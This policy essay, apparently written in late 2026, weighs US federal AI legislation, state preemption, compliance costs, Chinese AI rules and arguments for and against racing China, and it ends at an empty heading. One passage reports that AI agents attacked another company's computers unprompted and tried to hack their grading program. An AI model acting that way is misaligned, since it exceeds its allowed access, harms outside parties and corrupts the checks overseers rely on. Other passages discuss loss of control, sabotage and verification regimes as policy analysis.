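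In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the first serious attempt to write one, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. In exchange, it would have placed binding federal duties on the largest developers for the first time, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes.

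Two software industry associations supported the draft. Unions and consumer groups objected, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, one of them, still objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He is right that a lot can go wrong in three years. But if AI moves that fast, a delay of some months also matters more than it would in other industries, which is what his opponents fear.

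### How the FRONTIER Act changed

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft's writers split it into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill's four other sponsors came from both parties. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version, but not the full text. The table compares the three stages, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the July bill and mainly a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues for the revision.

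| | Discussion draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that give way | Those on how developers build models, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Only those less protective than the federal law |
| Independent assessment | Licensed auditors check every six months that large developers follow their own safety plans | Large developers have a yearly compliance audit. The very largest also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate | Adds disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement |
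| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | To a new Under Secretary of Commerce, with copies for state attorneys general who ask | Covers more incidents |
| Republican co-author | Obernolte | Obernolte | Obernolte has not signed on |

The July bill applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It classes a developer as "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and as "very large" if those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

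The biggest change between June and July was the addition of a verifier for the very largest developers, which judges whether their safety plans and precautions are good enough. The July bill keeps the audit of whether a company follows its own plan, but an auditor who checks only that has to pass a company that follows a poor plan. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on fresh findings. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

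The verifier applies a loose standard, under which precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier may count a lead over China as a benefit, the race argument could justify a good deal of risk. The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient, although the Under Secretary licenses them and congressional auditors would report on their independence every year. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act when a verifier finds a gap in a company's precautions, instead of only when a catastrophe is close.

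The July bill's preemption was already narrower than the draft's. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, and their protections for minors, but they would lose control of the subjects that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. For example, New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California gives them 15 days in most cases. If the federal deadline were also 15 days, the July bill would probably let companies ignore New York's shorter one, while the November revision would let New York keep it.

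A state could require faster reports but weaker audits than federal law, and a court would probably have to decide which law is more protective. A federal floor would also give industry much less than it wanted, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state. Democrat Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, has said he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte said in November that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before Democrats take over on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set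 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

### What the rules cost

This argument depends heavily on the costs of regulation, but there are few measurements of them. The most widely used estimate comes from CCIA, the technology trade group, which calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because it assumes businesses would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate therefore can't be evidence that state laws slow adoption, because CCIA assumed that they do.

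A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up to comply with the planned EU AI Act, and about €71,000 a year running it. That cost would be significant for a start-up but negligible for a company that trains frontier models.

Nobody has measured what the FRONTIER Act would cost, but its thresholds allow a rough upper estimate. If a very large developer spent $100 million on audits and verification over three years, a deliberately high guess, compliance would add at most 1 percent to its AI development spending, because the bill's definition covers only developers that have spent at least $10 billion in that time. Delay could hurt developers more than the expense, but the bill has no waiting period before release, and a developer can publish the required report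 on a new model on the day it launches. The government could stop a model only through an emergency order. OpenAI's own decisions to pause training in 2026 delayed it longer than anything the bill would routinely require.

Complaints about the patchwork of state AI laws tend to overstate how many there are. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Many of those laws cover subjects such as deepfakes or state agencies' use of AI, and don't affect how anyone trains a model. The laws that matter most to frontier developers are the three in California, New York and Illinois, which overlap a good deal. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's usual one.

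The patchwork does the most damage where two laws conflict. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. Spending more on compliance can't fully resolve such a conflict. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard. These are good arguments for a national law on consumer AI, but they have less to do with the race against China, since a small company that withdraws its chatbot from one state was probably not going to build the world's best model.

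### What Chinese law requires

China imposed binding rules on its AI companies before any American state passed a frontier safety law. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file its algorithm with the authorities, pass a security assessment and keep the chatbot's output in line with "core socialist values". In practice, it cannot launch until officials accept its filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

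This is more government checking before release than the FRONTIER Act or the state laws it targets would impose, so China does not let its companies do as they like.

A more careful version of the claim, that China regulates AI but does so lightly, is harder to dismiss. The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and companies' internal use. They are mostly about censorship and social stability, so they limit what a chatbot may say about the Communist Party much more than how powerful a model a company may train. Regulators have also tried not to hinder companies. Abiri recounts that they dropped a plan to license every service in advance and a requirement that all output be true. He cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

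But most of this is also true of the American bills, which let companies train what they like unless an emergency arises. The two countries' rules differ greatly in purpose, but neither has an obvious large effect on the speed of frontier research. DeepSeek became a serious competitor while the Interim Measures applied to its chatbot, and its founder complained about chips, not filings. If America's lead in compute is close to as large as the sponsors of S.Res. 490 claim, a few weeks of audit work are unlikely to decide the contest.

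### When people have to choose

Polls can show whether voters would accept slower progress in return for safety, but they can't settle whether rules slow developers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites covers only one side of the tradeoff between safety and speed. In it, 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People may well want more regulation while assuming that it wouldn't slow progress.

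In spring 2025, Gallup asked people whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed, with large majorities for the rules in both parties. The question did not mention China. Respondents were divided in the Politico poll described earlier, which raised the prospect of America falling behind. Other differences between the surveys, including the year between them, may explain part of the gap. Still, the mention of a rival seems to account for much of it, which would explain why politicians who oppose regulation mention China so often.

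### Abiri's reply

Gilad Abiri teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law and is affiliated with Yale. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race and fix the problems after it has won. He accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. He mostly leaves aside other critics' arguments that there is no race or that cooperation would be better. He identifies three promises made for deregulation and rejects each.

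Abiri disputes the first promise, a lasting lead, because AI is software and spreads quickly. He cites Stanford's *AI Index*, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears within months, he argues, it makes no sense to give up safety permanently to get one. The figures end in early 2025 and come from users' ratings of chatbots, which can miss differences in harder work, so they show that an apparent lead can shrink quickly but not how large the gap is now.

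Abiri disputes the second promise, faster innovation, by arguing that well-designed rules often help companies innovate. Companies report that good governance frameworks streamline their work, investors prefer markets with clear rules, and uncertainty about liability can paralyse a business. Much of his evidence comes from environmental law, where research reviews have generally found that rules have small effects on competitiveness. He writes that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry.

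This is the weakest part of his reply. Tesla did earn a lot from selling regulatory credits, but both companies also had generous subsidies, and BYD had the support of the Chinese state. Emission limits also give companies a clear target, while nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI system is safe. The environmental research makes it plausible that good AI rules would hold companies back only a little, which is enough for Abiri's case. It doesn't show that AI rules speed up innovation.

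The third promise is national security, and Abiri considers it the most dangerous of the three. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which deregulation would make easier by removing disclosure requirements and liability. The next threat is biological weapons, because frontier models could guide small groups through work that only a few state laboratories could once do. In the long term, countries that race to build artificial general intelligence may deploy systems they can't control. A country that deregulates faces all these dangers at home, whether or not it is ahead of China. When its rivals reason the same way, the result is the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title.

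Abiri sees the same reasoning in Beijing, where Xi Jinping has urged officials to master core AI technologies while warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri concedes that the evidence about China is more circumstantial, because outsiders can't see how the government makes its decisions.

If Abiri is right about the security threats, the United States needs rules, but not necessarily state ones. A strong federal law that overrode every state law could do everything he asks for. His article is therefore a strong argument against the 2025 moratorium, which included no replacement for state law, but a much weaker one against the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

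### What defenders can answer

Abiri defends well-designed rules, but a sceptic can reply that legislators often write bad ones. Johnson's September warning was partly about this, since he objected to Congress acting in a hurry. Colorado passed its AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later, though the lawsuits make it hard to tell whether the legislature was fixing a mistake or giving in. Bad rules are also hard to remove once companies and officials have organised their work around them. An expiry date can limit the damage, and the June draft would have ended its audit requirements after three years unless Congress renewed them.

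Bad rules can also entrench the largest firms. Compliance has fixed costs, which Google can spread over far more revenue than a start-up can. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were strictest.

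Rules that burden smaller AI companies could hurt America's chances of winning, because competition between several strong laboratories is one of the country's advantages. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to avoid this problem with spending thresholds, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". But a growing company would take on new duties just as it became able to challenge the leaders. Saxena quotes Democrat Sam Liccardo as saying that the large developers already support disclosure and outside audits. They may do so out of responsibility, because they know they can afford it, or both.

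Defenders can also use Abiri's point about fast diffusion against him. If Chinese companies are only months behind and publish their models for anyone to download, American rules can't keep dangerous abilities out of the world. A terrorist could use a Chinese model, and the United States would have slowed its own companies for nothing. This is a good objection to any claim that domestic rules are enough, but it doesn't show that they are useless. As long as American companies lead, dangerous abilities will tend to appear in American models first. Rules could then give the government some months to prepare before those abilities spread, for example by fixing vulnerable software or tightening checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

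## The case that a lead makes safety possible

A government gets those months of preparation only while its own companies are ahead. Some people who fear dangerous AI therefore want the United States to seek a lead for the sake of safety. They argue that only a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down, set standards that others will have to adopt, and bargain from strength. They add that a democracy should hold the lead, because whoever holds it will have great power over everyone else.

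Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead makes safety possible in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays he published in June 2024. He thought that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, and that such systems could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He expected that period to be the most dangerous, because the systems would change faster than anyone could study them. A country with a two-year lead could use some of it for extra work on alignment, the task of making AI systems do what their makers intend, but a two-month lead would leave no time for this. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for nonproliferation and safety norms.

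AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, roughly when he predicted. He also expected the US government to take charge of frontier development by 2027 or 2028, in something like the wartime Manhattan Project, but private companies still ran it in December 2026. His plan therefore lacks the single decision-maker who was supposed to use the lead.

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for an "entente" of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version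 of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He was writing mainly about peace and democracy, and said little there about using the lead to make AI safer.

### What Amodei asked for in 2026

Safety became the main subject in September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. Two things changed his mind. First, AI had started to help build its successors, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

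He does not ask companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that they should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm it. He proposes three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks training processes as well as finished models, and reports incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
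2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law may forbid competitors to make such an agreement, so governments would have to help.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take the problem of verification seriously.

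Amodei argues that American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese companies are free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, and protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

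He also describes four possible levels of agreement with China. The two governments could begin by banning AI assistance for biological weapons, and then require tests of powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The highest level is a full pause, which he considers unlikely because neither side could easily verify it.

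*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants America to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

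### What has to be true at each step

The plan has four steps: gain a lead, protect it, give up part of it to work on safety, and use it to obtain agreements. Each step depends on different assumptions, so someone could accept one step and doubt the next.

To gain a lead, America needs an advantage it can control and China can't easily offset. Anthropic agrees with the sponsors of S.Res. 490 that this advantage is compute. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy at Anthropic, made access to chips and chipmaking tools the main point of his Senate testimony. In a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic added that America and its allies mainly had to avoid squandering their existing advantage. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer replying to an earlier Amodei essay objects that export controls may change the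 pace of competition but can't stop the rest of the world from reaching more advanced AI. Amodei could accept that and keep most of his argument, because his plan requires a delay rather than a permanent monopoly.

The United States could also lose its lead through theft. Spies who copied a frontier model's weights would immediately gain the result of months of training, and they could pass on a good research idea in a conversation. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was far too weak to keep out a determined state. Tighter security slows research because fewer people can share ideas and code. Distillation is even harder to prevent, because a company has to let customers query its model to sell it, and a competitor can pose as a customer.

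Using a lead to slow down makes sense only if researchers know what to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks they now do, because current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), more testing and better everyday operations. But two years may achieve much less if alignment needs a theoretical breakthrough, because nobody can predict when one will come.

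A rival will sign an agreement only if it expects to do worse without one and trusts the leader to keep its promises. A larger lead makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, because a country that has nearly won has less to lose by breaking its word. Both sides also need a way to check compliance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Satellites could count missiles, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

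### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose that American companies are 12 months ahead, so that Chinese ones would need a year at normal speed to reach today's American level. If the Americans now work at half speed, they make six months' progress in a year while China makes twelve, so the lead falls to six months after one year and disappears after two. America has then taken two years to make one year's progress, which gives it one extra year, equal to its original lead. Slowing down by a different amount would change how quickly the lead ran out but not the total extra time. If China keeps its normal pace, America can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind.

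Anthropic's May paper predicts a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if America closes the loopholes in its controls quickly enough, according to the blog gu-log (2026). Amodei's extra year or two would use up all of that lead. He also expects the botnet danger as early as 2027, a year before the date of that forecast.

Export controls could change this calculation by slowing China. If American companies worked at three-quarters speed and a shortage of chips held Chinese companies to half speed, the Americans would make nine months' progress in a year and the Chinese six, so the lead would grow by three months. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei wants America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both can happen, but only if the controls slow China more than pacing slows America. Chinese companies that learn from American models would probably also slow down somewhat if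 those models improved more slowly. Nobody has shown that these effects would be large enough, and people disagree about how big the lead is now.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the research group AI Futures Project says he believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping them. He would therefore reverse the order of Amodei's plan. America would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, America would fall back on using its lead, resuming research as slowly as it could without losing and trying to slow China down as well.

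*America First*, by mtslive, raises a more optimistic possibility. It starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether the country could therefore control the pace of AI development alone. If China is that far behind, America could slow down for some time without any agreement. This should appeal to the people who boast most about the American lead, but they are often the ones who say that any delay would hand China the victory.

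### Whether the leader would ever slow down

A leader with time to work on safety may not use it, because it can always find a reason to wait until its lead is a little larger. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's concern has not been enough to make him delay Anthropic's public share sale, and concludes that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Anthropic has also had other uses in mind for a lead. In an investor pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

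In reply, Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence along with the good practices, and that those practices are still inadequate.

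Even a well-meaning company has to compete with other American companies, a problem that Aschenbrenner's government project would have avoided. If Anthropic slows down alone, it may lose to OpenAI or Google long before a Chinese company catches up. The country could have a two-year lead over China while none of its companies felt able to slow down for two months. This is the best reason for Amodei's second step, and for legislation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to pace development, with little preparation.

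The government has shown no wish to give up any of the lead for safety. Trump answered the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts. If he is right, someone who doubts the dangers would rather keep a month of lead than use it for safety. Amodei needs officials who value the lead enough to defend it but fear the technology enough to give up some of the lead. Embedded evaluators could help by telling officials when to worry. But Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and the evaluators have no such power behind them.

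### Sabotage and the Manhattan trap

China might try to stop the United States from gaining such a lead. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm all others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt chaired the AI commission that reported to Congress in 2021. They argue that a rival who saw such a monopoly coming would try to prevent it. It could start with spying, then use hackers to spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres, which are large, fixed and hard to defend. They expect a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which no state could safely bid for a monopoly because the others could wreck the attempt.

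The three men want America to keep competing. They support making more chips at home and keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. But they oppose an open national project to get superintelligence first, since China would notice it and treat it as a threat.

Aschenbrenner foresaw this danger and hoped that his deal would spare America "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But he would make the offer when an American victory was already clear, which is also when China would have most reason to attack. An earlier offer would be safer, though China would have less reason to accept it. Supporters of a lead have a better answer, which is that sabotage is risky and might not work. Bombing American data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, and a cyberattack might only delay a project with good backups. Progress from better algorithms is also hard to see from abroad,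 so a rival might not know when to strike, though that uncertainty could also make it strike too early.

In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that might persuade America to race for superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. On these assumptions, a rival would have reason to go to war before the leader finished. Hurried developers would also be more likely to lose control of a system that could defeat a superpower. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it could ignore courts, legislatures and voters, which might end democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would do better under mutual restraint than by winning, and would race only because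 it feared that the other would. If so, a reliable way to verify restraint could solve much of the problem.

The best reply from defenders of a lead concerns loss of control. They can say that developers cut corners when a rival is close, so a lead of two years is safer than one of two months. But this assumes that the rival accepts its position. If China fell further behind, it might take more risks to catch up, and the leader would still have to solve alignment before its time ran out. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a related point by asking why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

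Defenders of a lead find it harder to answer the objection that it endangers democracy. Anthropic wants democracies to lead because their political systems can shape the rules for AI. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, argues that this divides the world too neatly into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that such power is unsafe in the hands of the United States under Trump. A defender could answer that American voters have just taken both chambers of Congress from the president's party, while Chinese voters can't remove Xi Jinping. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to trust anybody with a decisive advantage, which might let a government ignore the next election.

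### Chip limits together with mandatory testing

People who hold this view often talk about China the same way opponents of regulation do, but they want different laws. Johnson and Cruz see time spent on compliance as time lost to China, while Amodei wants a lead largely because it would give America time for testing, and he sees chip limits as the way to get that time.

His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came with a detailed proposal for such rules. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It now wants qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much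 as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state laws, Mowshowitz reports.

Whether the United States could adopt these measures and keep its lead depends on which ones are included. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. But the estimate does not cover a speed limit, which is meant to slow companies down. A China hawk could therefore accept Amodei's testing rules and still reject his speed limit.

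These policies would also benefit Anthropic's business. Chip limits and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ask how far commercial interests explain its positions. The testing rules would burden Anthropic too, though less than they would burden a smaller developer.

As of early December 2026, Congress is much closer to adopting the chip export limits than the testing rules. If the export bills pass without the testing rules, the United States may get a longer lead but will have no law requiring anyone to use it to improve safety.

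## The case that the race is a misleading description

Amodei, Cruz and Huang want different laws, but all three accept that America is competing with China for a lead in AI and that the lead matters a great deal. A number of researchers think this picture is wrong. They make four separate claims:

1. China is not running the race that American politicians describe.
2. AI has no finish line, so nobody can win.
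3. The people who tell the story of a race gain from it.
4. If enough people believe the story, it may come true.

Someone can accept any of these arguments and reject the others. The first and last are even in tension, because talk of a race that doesn't exist today could change what governments do and create one by next year.

### From a warning to a denial

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, made this case early in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), only months after China published its 2017 plan. They treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers. An actual race could push developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, but talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the point, arguing that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative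 or a harsh reality".

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the race rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors, and he thinks China isn't trying to win this one.

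He uses "race" in a narrow sense, to mean a contest to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or superintelligence beyond it, and to turn that into lasting power over every other country. He accepts that AI might someday make a lead permanent, as the dominance doctrine predicts. But he denies that China's government is acting on that belief, and says the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

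Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, updated the argument to October 2026. They warn that a country that races could lose, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. They are more cautious about China than Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing only that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They cite him for much of this, so the two papers are not independent evidence about China.

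### China's stated aims

The 2017 plan is the hardest Chinese text for the critics to explain. The State Council opened it by calling on China to seize a strategic opportunity and build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which it described as a new focus of international competition. It also wanted civilian and military developers to share their work. An American who read the plan in 2017 could reasonably conclude that China meant to compete. But China could meet the plan's 2030 targets without building AGI. They are largely industrial, and include a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth 10 trillion.

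In August 2025 the State Council followed it with "AI Plus", a policy mainly about adoption. It sets targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The document never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. The policy's most urgent purpose is to help an economy with an ageing population. But it also supports research on the basic design of models, so officials have not ignored frontier AI.

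Chinese leaders have mentioned general AI elsewhere. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing it. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". These phrases are weaker than they look in English, because the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose" AI, and officials may use it to mean a tool that works in many industries. Transformer notes that China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

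The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of its goals than its wording. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, report that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government also hasn't tried to centralise compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Beijing could keep a goal secret, but it would struggle to conceal that it was taking several hundred thousand scarce chips from companies that all want them.

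### The evidence that China competes for the frontier

Chinese companies have been much more open about their ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI the company's main objective in February 2025, and Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Chinese AI companies also work hard to keep up. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such copying suggests an interest in reaching the frontier, though a follower would also be expected to copy.

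The state helps to pay for all this. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics over five years, which Amadori and colleagues attribute to the government. The bank offered the money to the whole industry, so only some of it could reach frontier laboratories. Amadori and colleagues also cite reports that the authorities have told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. These warnings are a small step towards the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, which Rendall and colleagues argue is missing from today's rivalry.

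Critics answer that Chinese spending is far too low for a serious attempt at AGI. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, Transformer reports, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But low spending may reflect an inability to buy enough chips rather than a lack of ambition, and a supporter of export controls would say this shows that the controls are working.

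China's military has its own aims for AI. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentization", the spread of AI through every part of warfare. A Hoover Institution paper describes the American and Chinese militaries as both seeking a disruptive or even decisive advantage. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and estimated total spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. In 2022, Xi Jinping told the party congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Drones and target-finding software could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, but a military can buy them without pursuing AGI.

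The first claim is therefore true only in a narrow form. China competes in AI commercially and militarily, and its best companies want to reach the frontier, but there is little public evidence that its leaders have bet on AGI as a route to world dominance. That would be less reassuring if a Chinese company built a system that could take over AI research, because the government could seize it within days, whatever its earlier plans.

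### The size of the American lead

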